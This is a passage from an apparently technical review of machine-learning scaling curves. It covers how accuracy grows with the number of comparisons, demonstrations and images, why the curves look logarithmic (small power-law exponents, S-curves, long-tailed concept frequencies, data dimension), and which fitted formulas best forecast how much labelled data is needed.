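Aouad and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to this bound. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers and so rank the whole group. The model can then choose the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the improvement is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of only about √2 when M is large. The same formula holds for noisy labels, because the share of comparisons that each answer wins still gives a good ranking once the group is large enough.

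The result also implies how far to train. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by 2.3, which justifies letting K grow by about 2.3. Under this theory, if K stays fixed below the level the comparisons could support, extra comparisons bring no further gain.

### Testing the square root of the logarithm

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and the true rewards. The team used each trained model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward it achieved.

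The square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this reward when the labels were free of noise. With added random noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96%. Formulas based on M itself or its square root fitted much worse.

The plain logarithm came much closer to matching the square-root formula. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square-root formula, and the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fit very slightly better, but again the difference was not significant. For the two larger models with noise-free labels, the square-root formula fit significantly better.

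Such close results are expected, because if both curves give the same rewards at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ between those points by more than about 4% of the total rise. The gap grows beyond that range. For a further hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, the plain logarithm predicts an additional improvement equal to 74% of the rise already seen, while the square-root formula predicts 59%.

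The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the theory behind it. The proof covers a model that chooses only among answers that appeared in the comparisons, whereas the model in the experiment had to generalise to new answers and new prompts. The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Much of the improvement may have come from this variety. Adding comparisons for the same prompts could give a flatter curve, as extra demonstrations in the same rooms did for robots.

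A reward model also gives each answer one fixed score, even if random noise sometimes hides it, whereas people differ in what they want. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing with human preferences as a next step. So far, the formula describes only how well small models learn a large model's preferences.

### Demonstrations that help and demonstrations that don't

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve for demonstrations and about whether adding more keeps helping. Some find that it does, while others find that a few hundred examples are enough or even best.

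Yuan and colleagues (2023) reported a logarithmic relation in mathematics, with a model's accuracy rising by about the same amount each time the number of worked solutions doubled. Models that were better to begin with gained less. Nakano and colleagues found a similar pattern in WebGPT, where each doubling of the demonstrations raised the reward model's score for the system's answers by about 0.13 points. At that difference, judges would prefer its answers to those of a system trained on half as many demonstrations about 53% of the time.

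Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a power law with a floor to the loss after fine-tuning. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to choose how much data to take from each subject. This needn't conflict with logarithmic growth in accuracy, since loss is a different measure and a power law can look logarithmic over a limited range.

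In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on questions about places and tested them on other factual questions, without giving them reference material. Accuracy rose as the number of training examples increased from 60 to 240, then usually fell. With 1,920 examples, it was up to 14% lower than with 240.

The test questions in this study covered different facts from the fine-tuning examples, so the examples could only teach the model to retrieve what it had already learned in pretraining. Apparently, 240 examples were enough for that, and further examples altered the model without adding useful knowledge. Undoing up to 90% of fine-tuning's changes to the parameters often left accuracy unharmed and sometimes raised it by more than ten points. Accuracy suffered most when the training questions covered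 facts the model hadn't learned in pretraining. With 1,920 such examples, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 45%, compared with 58% when the examples covered facts it had partly learned.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models on demonstrations of long step-by-step reasoning written by other language models. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied the number of different demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

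| Different demonstrations | Passes | Olmo3, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3 on 400 demonstrations repeated 128 times gave results more than twice as good as training it once on 51,200. The learning rate was the one that worked best for the single pass, so poor tuning of that run is unlikely to explain the gap.

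Much of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit. Olmo3 finished 24% of its answers within the limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. A model that doesn't finish can't give a final answer, so the single-pass score is a poor measure of how much reasoning it had learned.

These results show that a model may need several passes over extra demonstrations before it can benefit from them. The smallest model did best with 6,400 different demonstrations and lost more than half its accuracy when it repeated 400 instead. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from repeating comparisons, possibly because each comparison teaches a reward model only one choice, while a long demonstration contains thousands of words to imitate.

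Whether more demonstrations helped also depended on their quality. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3 on solutions to mathematics problems written by two other models, making 16 passes over the solutions each time. Going from 400 to 1,600 solutions raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% when a model with 8 billion parameters had written them, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a model with 0.6 billion parameters had. Training steps also quadrupled in both cases, so the first gain can't all be due to new examples, but longer training on the smaller model's weak solutions didn't help by itself.

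Solutions from the larger model worked about as well when their final answer was wrong as when it was right. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong ones came from harder problems, which may have made the attempts more instructive. For a team buying such demonstrations, the difficulty of the problems and the skill of the person or model solving them may matter more than the number of solutions.

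## Why the curve can look logarithmic

Researchers have measured roughly logarithmic curves for web photographs, easily confused words, videos of human hands and comparisons of chatbot answers. These tasks have so little in common that a general explanation seems more likely than a separate one for each. The curves could be power laws with small exponents or the middle sections of S-curves, both of which look straight on a semi-log plot. Or, if a few things in the world are common and most are rare, a model that learns them one by one can improve with the logarithm of the data. For reward models, the proof about the best of many random draws may be a further reason.

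### A power law with a small exponent

Suppose the error is E at some starting size n0 and then follows a power law. Writing the power as an exponential gives

error = E (n/n0)^(-β) = E e^(-β ln(n/n0))

where ln is the natural logarithm. When x is small, e^(-x) is close to 1 - x. So as long as β ln(n/n0) is small,

error ≈ E (1 - β ln(n/n0))

and accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of n. With E as a fraction, the initial slope is about 230 E β percentage points per tenfold increase.

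The table shows an example with 70% error at 10 million images and an exponent of 0.1. The straight line passes through the power law's values at 10 million and 300 million images.

| Images | Accuracy under the power law | Accuracy on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 30 million | 37.3 | 36.5 |
| 100 million | 44.4 | 43.7 |
| 300 million | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| 3 billion | 60.4 | 63.8 |
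| 30 billion | 68.6 | 77.5 |

Over the first four sizes, the ones Google tested in 2017, the two columns differ by at most 0.8 points, a gap few experiments are precise enough to detect. At 30 billion images they differ by almost nine points. The straight line reaches 100% at about 1.3 trillion images, where the power law gives 78%.

The curve looks straighter when the exponent multiplied by the logarithm of the range is smaller. With an exponent of 0.3, close to what Baidu measured for images and speech, accuracy would rise from 30% to 75% over the same four sizes. The two middle points would lie about five points above a straight line between the first and last, which is a clearly visible bend. The two known COCO scores from the 2017 study would imply an exponent of only 0.03 if the error had no floor. A power law with that exponent stays within about 0.1 points of a straight line over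 a thirtyfold range.

### The middle of an S-curve

A score with a lower and an upper limit can produce a straight stretch in another way. Suppose each test question has a threshold, an amount of training data above which the model answers it correctly. Accuracy is then the share of questions whose thresholds the dataset has passed. If the thresholds cluster around a typical size on a logarithmic axis, accuracy plotted on that axis rises slowly at first, then quickly and in a nearly straight line as the dataset passes the cluster, then slowly again.

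We can write the S-curve from Viering and Loog's list in terms of h, the amount of data at which the score is halfway between its starting level s and its final level t:

score = s + (t - s) / (1 + (n/h)^(-d))

With x = d ln(n/h), the fraction of the rise completed so far is

1 / (1 + e^(-x)) = 1/2 + x/4 - x³/48 + ...

The first two terms form a straight line in ln n. The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so its expansion has no x² term and it starts to bend only with the much smaller x³ term. A power law does have an x² term, so the middle of an S-curve can look even straighter than a power law.

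Suppose accuracy on a test follows an S-curve that rises from 0 towards 90%, with d = 0.5, and reaches 45% at 55 million images. At 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, accuracy is 26.9%, 38.2%, 51.7% and 63.0%. These values rise by 36 points but stay within 0.4 points of a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images. Outside this range, the line is too low at 1 million images (2.5%, compared with 10.7% on the S-curve) and too high at 3 billion (87.5%, compared with 79.3%).

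*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence that the limits of a score bend its curve in this way. The team trained language models of several sizes at Meta, tested them on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and fitted a power law to the logit of accuracy, ln(accuracy / (1 - accuracy)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so going from 88% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 73%. On this scale, one smooth formula described models of different sizes well. It isn't exactly the S-curve above, in which the logit is a straight line in ln n. Model size and the amount of training text grew together, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of data, let alone labelled data.

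The S-curve describes how the thresholds are spread but doesn't explain why some questions need much more data than others. One possible reason is that they are about rarer things.

### Rare concepts learned one at a time

In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and a great many are rare. In English text, for instance, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This pattern is called Zipf's law.

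Suppose that a task consists of K separate concepts, such as types of bird, words or facts, and that the frequency of concept i is proportional to 1/i. The frequencies must add up to 1, so

frequency of concept i = 1 / (iH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

Among n training examples, concept i appears about n/(iH) times. If the model needs to see a concept k times to learn it, it learns every concept for which n/(iH) is at least k. These are the concepts from 1 up to

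m = n / (kH)

Now suppose that test cases follow the same frequencies. The share of them that the model has covered is the total frequency of the first m concepts:

share covered = (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) / H ≈ (ln m + 0.58) / (ln K + 0.58)

The share covered rises linearly with ln n because ln m = ln n - ln(kH). The rise stops when m reaches K and nothing is left to learn.

Each tenfold increase in data lets a model learn roughly ten times as many new concepts as the previous increase did, but each new concept is only a tenth as common, so together they add the same amount to accuracy.

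The next table shows this calculation for 100,000 concepts that each take ten sightings to learn. The last column shows the results when the test contains every concept equally often.

| Training examples | Concepts learned | Share of test cases covered, natural mix | Share covered, every concept equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,209 | 10 | 24% | 0.01% |
| 12,090 | 100 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 120,900 | 1,000 | 62% | 1% |
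| 1.2 million | 10,000 | 81% | 10% |
| 12 million | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With the natural mix, each tenfold increase in data adds 19 points. If the model needed 20 sightings instead of ten, it would need twice as much data for the same score, but the slope would stay the same. A longer list of concepts lowers the slope, to about 14 points per tenfold increase with 10 million concepts.

In the last column, where every concept counts equally, the score instead grows in proportion to n, so nearly all the improvement comes at the largest values of n. ImageNet and many other benchmarks have the same number of test pictures in every category. If the concepts were simply the categories, the long-tail explanation would imply accelerating curves on such tests. The explanation can still work if the concepts are finer than the labels, for example unusual poses, backgrounds or camera angles within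 each category.

### Steeper tails and a synthetic check

Frequencies can fall off faster than 1/i. Suppose they are proportional to i^(-α), with α greater than 1, and let Z be the sum that makes them add up to 1. The model now learns concepts up to

m = (n / (kZ))^(1/α)

The error is the total frequency of all the concepts beyond m, which for a very long list is roughly

m^(-(α-1)) / ((α - 1)Z)

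Substituting the first expression into the second gives

error ∝ n^(-(α-1)/α)

This is a power law with exponent (α - 1)/α. The exponent is 0.5 when α is 2, 0.33 when α is 1.5 and 0.09 when α is 1.1. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the curve looks more like a logarithm. The logarithmic law is the limit at α = 1, and it requires a finite list of concepts because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Baidu's exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 would correspond to values of α between about 1.08 and 1.54.

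In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derived the same exponent and proved that it does not depend on how many times the model needs to see an item. They tested the exponent on an artificial task, training a small network to reproduce 1,000 different tokens. They controlled how common each token was, used 1,000 to 100,000 training samples, and measured how fast the error fell.

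| α | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The predictions were off by only 0.015 on average. But the task was designed to satisfy the theory's main assumption, since learning one token reveals nothing about any other. The experiment therefore tests the algebra, but not whether photographs or sentences behave like independent tokens.

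The result for α = 1.3 is also puzzling. With only 1,000 tokens, even the rarest appears once on average in about 28,000 samples. Larger datasets add few new tokens, so the error should fall much faster than the formula predicts, yet the measured exponent was close to the prediction. One possible reason is that the number of training steps grew with the dataset, as in Google's 2017 experiment. If the network was slow to learn rare tokens even after seeing them, some of the measured improvement came from longer training.

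An earlier paper, *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), derived an equivalent formula from a model that only memorises its examples. It calls this model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but suggests that the model captures a true reason for power laws. It also notes that not every distribution of concepts leads to a power law.

### Accuracy on rare and common concepts

If the long tail matters in practice, models should do better on concepts that appear often in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, using 4,029 concepts from 27 image tasks. They examined ten models that match images with captions and 24 that generate images from text. The training datasets held between 3 million and 400 million captioned images.

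The team counted an appearance of a concept only when the caption contained its name and a separate network found it in the picture. The second check was necessary because many captions don't describe their pictures. In one collection, the picture and text had no concept in common in 36% of the pairs.

Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The pattern held across network designs, datasets and tasks, although some curves dipped slightly for the most common concepts. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

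Networks might do better on common concepts only because the training data contains pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check, the researchers removed the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell sharply, but the straight-line pattern remained. They also found this pattern in networks trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. This second control is especially useful because a concept that is rare on the web may be common in an artificial dataset.

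The team then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty networks scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger networks, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each extra point on ImageNet, so frequency alone doesn't determine accuracy.

These results support a link between frequency and accuracy, but they don't quite fit the derivation above, in which a model learns nothing about a concept until it has trained on k examples of it. The measured accuracy rises gradually instead. Averaging could explain the difference, because the plots group concepts of similar frequency. If some concepts take ten pictures to learn and others take 10,000, the group's average accuracy will rise smoothly even if each concept is learned suddenly.

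Alternatively, accuracy on each concept may grow with the logarithm of that concept's frequency, which would explain the curve without Zipf's law. Ten times as much data from the same source contains ten times as many examples of every concept, so accuracy on each one would rise by the same number of points, and so would the average.

### What comparing concepts can't show

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data on a concept to improve linearly. But they compared different concepts in the same dataset, rather than adding pictures of one concept and measuring the change. The two experiments may give different slopes.

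Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A network must distinguish a tropical kingbird from several very similar birds, while a dog is easy to tell from most other things in photographs. If rarer concepts do tend to be harder, the comparison exaggerates how much extra pictures of a rare concept would help. On the other hand, pictures of one bird can help a network recognise others, so enlarging the whole dataset could help a rare concept more than its own frequency suggests.

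Kandpal, Deng and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They studied how well language models answer factual questions, such as where the poet Dante was born. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. In a hand-checked sample of 300 of these documents, about 60% contained relevant information, and 33% contained enough to answer the question.

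BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained ten documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points per tenfold increase, although the documents were unlabelled text.

Two checks indicate that questions about rare facts were not unusually difficult to understand. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and language models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern. The checks don't rule out that some rare facts are harder to memorise, because they tested reading an answer rather than remembering it.

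The team's strongest evidence comes from retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a selection of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and very little on those that had few, which the first model had mostly failed to answer anyway.

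This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, but the experiment only compared keeping all of them with deleting all of them. Deleting 90% of the documents for some questions and 99% for others would have tested the logarithmic curve directly, by showing how accuracy on the same question changes with each tenfold reduction.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger web collections would solve the problem. They expected only small gains from five times as much text, and the slope across questions suggests a gain of about seven points. A different collection might not help either. When they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents, five separately gathered collections gave very similar rankings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

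They also estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends a straight line from 176 billion parameters across almost seven more tenfold increases. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that failures on uncommon facts persist even though larger models have improved average performance.

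### Why the exponents are so small

Small exponents make curves look logarithmic, but older theories predicted much larger ones. The average of n noisy measurements typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The same reasoning, applied to the gap between a model's error on its training data and its true error, suggests an exponent of 0.5.

A second argument gives an exponent of 1. When a fixed model is fitted to n examples, its parameters differ from their best values by about 1/√n. The loss is flat at its minimum, so small parameter errors raise it in proportion to their square, or 1/n. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to neural networks and confirms it on real datasets, using networks that were small relative to the amount of data.

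With an exponent of 0.5, ten times as much data removes 68% of the error above the floor, and with an exponent of 1 it removes 90%, so neither curve would look logarithmic over a wide range of dataset sizes. Hestness and colleagues noted that existing theory did not explain the much smaller exponents they measured.

The two results can both be true because they describe different situations. The exponent of 1 applies when a fixed model is approaching the lowest error it can reach. Baidu's team kept enlarging its models, so data was the main limit. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds the same division in simple, exactly solvable models. The exponent for a scarce resource depends on the details of the data and the model, while the exponent for a plentiful one is 1.

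One explanation for the small exponents is that the data has many dimensions. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle, the lighting or the shape of an object. The number of these ways is called the intrinsic dimension, d.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, imagine a model that divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and makes a simple prediction within each. In d dimensions, halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many, so the width of each of N cells is proportional to N^(-1/d).

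If the model fits a sloping line or plane within each cell, its predictions miss by an amount proportional to the square of the width. The usual loss squares that miss again, so

loss ∝ (width)^4 ∝ N^(-4/d)

Here N is the size of the model. Bahri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the amount of data. With n training examples, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example is proportional to n^(-1/d). If the right answer changes smoothly, a model that has learned the nearby example will be only slightly wrong on the new one. They expect the loss to fall at least as fast as n^(-2/d), and typically as n^(-4/d) or faster if the model fits sloping pieces well.

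If d = 40, the exponent 4/d is 0.1, the value in the worked example at the start of this section. Baidu's exponents would correspond to about 11 to 57 dimensions. The theory may also explain why changing a model's design barely altered the slope in Baidu's experiments, since the number of dimensions depends mainly on the data and the task.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory with networks that learned to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them choose the number of inputs, from 2 to 19. To measure the dimension d, they compared the distances from each data point to its two nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d.

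The theory did less well on real language. Under the theory, the exponent for model size should be at least 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and it can be higher because some problems are simpler than they look. The exponent was about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions if it equals 4/d. The researchers measured at least 90, which would give an exponent of no more than 0.044. This doesn't contradict the theory, but a lower limit alone can't predict how much a larger dataset would help. Bahri and colleagues also found a good match for artificial tasks, and a "less clear" one for standard image datasets.

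They also found that merging image categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while using different images or adding noise changed it considerably. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on how finely people label them.

Researchers have not settled on an explanation for power laws of this kind. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the structure of the data as the leading hypothesis, but note that exponents can also change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists what determines the exponent as an open question.

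### How to tell the explanations apart

A well-fitting curve is not enough to show which explanation is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a power law appears whenever a model learns a task's components in order of importance and the importance of the remaining ones shrinks as a power of their rank. The components could be concepts, as in the long-tail derivation, or increasingly fine details of a smooth pattern. The explanations can also be true at the same time, since a long tail of concepts can produce a power law with a small exponent.

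Testing a wider range of dataset sizes would help distinguish the shapes. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, each tenfold increase in data brings a gain about a fifth smaller than the last. Along an S-curve, the gains grow and then shrink. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law and the test cases are a natural mix, the gains stay equal until the model has learned almost every concept.

It would be more revealing to train on data in which every concept is equally common. A model would then see all of them often enough to learn them at about the same time, and accuracy would jump instead of rising gradually. ImageNet comes close to this test at the level of categories. Baidu's largest subset had the same number of pictures in every category, yet the error still followed a power law. Differences in how common the categories were can't explain that curve, so any long tail must lie within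 the categories.

The long-tail explanation implies that, as the dataset grows, accuracy should level off on common cases before rare ones. Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 billion captioned images fits this well, because accuracy levelled off on ImageNet but not on the more varied household photographs. Banko and Brill's error analysis fits too, since more than half of the remaining mistakes involved words missing from the training text.

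The most direct experiment would vary the number of examples of selected concepts while keeping the rest of the data, the network and the length of training the same. Researchers could randomly assign each selected concept 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures, so that rare concepts were no harder on average than common ones. If accuracy on individual concepts then jumped at a threshold, the logarithmic curve would have to come from how concept frequencies are distributed. If accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase, the curve would come from how the network learns a single concept, and a more balanced dataset would not remove it.

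## Which formula best predicts results on larger datasets

Someone deciding whether to pay for more labels needs to predict the rest of the learning curve, whatever explains its shape. Researchers have fitted formulas to make such predictions since at least the 1990s. In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) used power laws to estimate how much data a model would need to reach an acceptable error rate, and whether collecting that data would be worth the cost. These forecasts depend heavily on which formula is used.

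### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Very different formulas can closely fit the same measurements and diverge only on larger datasets. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, show that this can happen even with a single formula when its constants vary. They pretrained a Vision Transformer on JFT-300M and tested it on ImageNet with ten labelled pictures per category. They fitted power laws with an error floor, fixing the exponent at values from 0.24 to 0.40 and adjusting the other two constants each time.

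All the curves nearly coincided over the range used for fitting, up to 500 million images processed, counting repeats. An exponent of 0.24 fitted these points best, but an exponent of 0.40 gave the best predictions between 1 and 2 billion images. A tenfold increase in images processed removes 42% of the error above the floor with the smaller exponent and 60% with the larger one. Both exponents fit the early points because a fast fall towards a high floor looks much like a slow fall towards a low one until the error gets close to one of the floors.

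Adding constants to a formula can improve its fit without necessarily making it better at predicting results on larger datasets. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) join several power laws end to end, and they note that the result can match any smooth curve if it has enough segments. A better way to compare formulas is to fit each one to results from the smaller datasets and see which best predicts the held-out results from the largest.

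### Four formulas on seven vision tasks

Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, did this with the logarithm and three rivals. Each formula has three fitted constants, a, b and c:

- power law: accuracy = a n^b + c
- logarithm: accuracy = a log(n + b) + c
- arctan: accuracy = (200/π) arctan(a n + b) + c
- algebraic root: accuracy = 100n / (1 + (a n)^b)^(1/b) + c

The arctan and the algebraic root level off at a ceiling, while the logarithm rises without limit. The power law levels off if the fitted b is negative and rises without limit if it is positive.

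Three of the seven tasks were image classification, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets have 50,000 small pictures each. The fourth task was object detection on PASCAL VOC. The other three used nuScenes and BDD100K, which contain pictures taken from cars.

For each task, the team trained the same network on growing subsets of the data. They fitted the formulas to results from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples (20%, 30% or 50% for PASCAL VOC), then used them to predict the scores after training on larger subsets, up to the full dataset. The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error in points, averaged over three runs. This measure gives large errors extra weight.

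| Task | Share used for fitting | Power law | Logarithm | Arctan | Algebraic root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 23.9 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 39.0 | 32.3 | 8.0 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 34.4 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 26.3 |
| PASCAL VOC, detection | 20% | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| nuScenes, detection in 3D | 10% | 6.6 | 0.8 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
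| BDD100K, segmentation | 10% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| nuScenes, map seen from above | 10% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The logarithm predicted better than the power law in 20 of the 21 combinations of task and share, but it was the best of the four formulas in only three. The arctan was best in 14, including all nine image classification tests.

One of the logarithm's three wins means little because, for 3D detection from 10% of the data, the team had measured only two points, too few to determine a formula with three constants. Results from small shares of the data also varied a great deal between runs. On CIFAR-100, the power law's error of 34 points had a standard deviation of 35, so the logarithm's apparent advantage there could be due to chance.

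Formulas fitted to half the data had to extrapolate to at most twice as much data, and at least one of them came within a point of the actual result on every task. Formulas fitted to 10% of the data had to extrapolate up to tenfold, usually from measurements that covered only a fivefold range.

### How small errors in accuracy become large errors in data

Buyers usually have a target accuracy and need to forecast how many examples will reach it. In the ImageNet experiment, the network reached 67% with 900,000 images. Formulas fitted to results from up to 600,000 images missed the accuracy at 900,000 by 1 to 6 points, but they missed the number of images needed to reach 67% by 120,000 to 310,000, or up to about a third. The error in the number of images grows as the curve flattens, because each extra point of accuracy then requires a larger multiple of the data.

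The arctan formula had by far the lowest prediction error on ImageNet when fitted to 10% of the data. Yet someone who used that fit to decide how many images were needed for 67% accuracy would have collected about 4.5 million in the first round, five times as many as necessary. This is probably because the formula has a ceiling, and as the curve nears it, the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. For example, if the fitted curve levels off at 67.25% and predicts 66% at 900,000 images, where the true accuracy is 67%, the gap must shrink from 1.25 points to 0.25 before the curve reaches 67%. That takes five times the data. If the ceiling were 66.9%, the curve would never reach the target.

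Collecting too little data was more common with the other three formulas: the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root. In a single round of collection, they fell short for at least some targets on every task except PASCAL VOC.

### Buying data in several rounds

Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds. After each round, the buyer retrains the model, refits the formula with the new result and estimates how much more data is needed. An optimistic formula, which tends to underestimate that amount, suits this method because the buyer can collect more data later but can't recover money spent on data they didn't need.

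Several rounds were not always enough to reach the target. For the ImageNet target that was hardest to predict, a buyer using the logarithm would have ended with 47% of the images needed after one round, 83% after three and 90% after five. The team therefore added a correction factor, aiming for a score somewhat above the real target. They chose the smallest margin that would have met every target on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the other tasks.

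With the correction and five rounds, the three optimistic formulas resulted in 1.03 to 2.5 times as much data as needed across all other tasks and targets. None was consistently the best.

The correction works badly when there is only one round of data collection. For the map task on nuScenes, the power law alone would have led to collecting 58% of the data needed for the worst-case target. With the correction, it would have led to collecting at least 25 times as much as needed for every target. A margin of a few points requires much more extra data when the curve is flat than when it is steep, so a margin chosen on one task can be badly wrong on another.

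For buyers with only one round of data collection left, the team suggests fitting eight formulas and using the highest and lowest estimates as a range. In image classification, the amount of data actually needed fell inside this range more than 80% of the time. But the range can be too wide to help. In 3D detection, when the formulas were fitted to 10% of the data, it ran from about half to 31 times the amount needed.

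These results come from simulations in which the team used straight lines to estimate scores between the dataset sizes they had measured. They also kept the network and the mix of examples the same. In practice, teams often change both between rounds, which changes the curve they are trying to predict.

### Why other studies rank the formulas differently

Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, found that the power law predicted better overall than the logarithm, the opposite of the result for vision tasks. They trained four kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks, on up to 130 public datasets. They fitted a power law, a logarithm and an exponential to the first quarter, half or three quarters of each learning curve. The exponential's predictions ranked between those of the other two.

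Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams compared the formulas. Brumen and colleagues gave the logarithm two constants and the power law three, while Lucas and colleagues gave both three. Brumen and colleagues also scored each prediction on the whole curve, including the points used for fitting, which favoured formulas that fitted the early points well. Many of their datasets were small, so the curves included more of the steep early stretch, where a logarithm with two constants is not very flexible.

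Results can differ even on the same dataset. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, repeated the CIFAR tests with the same type of network, again fitting formulas to 2% to 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the power law's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 39.0 in the earlier tests, and the arctan's was 2.9, compared with 8.0. On CIFAR-100, the power law's error was 4.0 points and the arctan's was 19.4. The power law was therefore more accurate than the arctan on both datasets, reversing the earlier ranking.

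The two teams used different subsets and training settings, which may explain much of this. Jain and colleagues also applied the power law to error instead of accuracy. A rising power law for accuracy can predict more than 100% accuracy, but a falling power law for error can't unless its floor is negative. How a team trains its models and fits its curves can matter more than its choice of formula.

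### Forecasts from a handful of examples

Jain and colleagues focused mainly on buyers who have only a few labelled examples per category. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on 16 image classification datasets, usually with one to five pictures per category, and predicted its accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% to 100% of each dataset.

On log-log axes, the error fell along a bend at first and along a straight line later. They therefore used a piecewise power law:

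log(error) = a + b log n + c (log n)², up to a switching point N

Beyond N, the curve continues as a straight line with the slope it had at N. A few points can't determine N reliably, so a second model, trained on the complete curves of other datasets, estimated it. The average prediction error was 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the power law and 9.3 for the arctan. The best possible choice of N would have reduced the error to 3.8, so much of the remaining error came from estimating N incorrectly.

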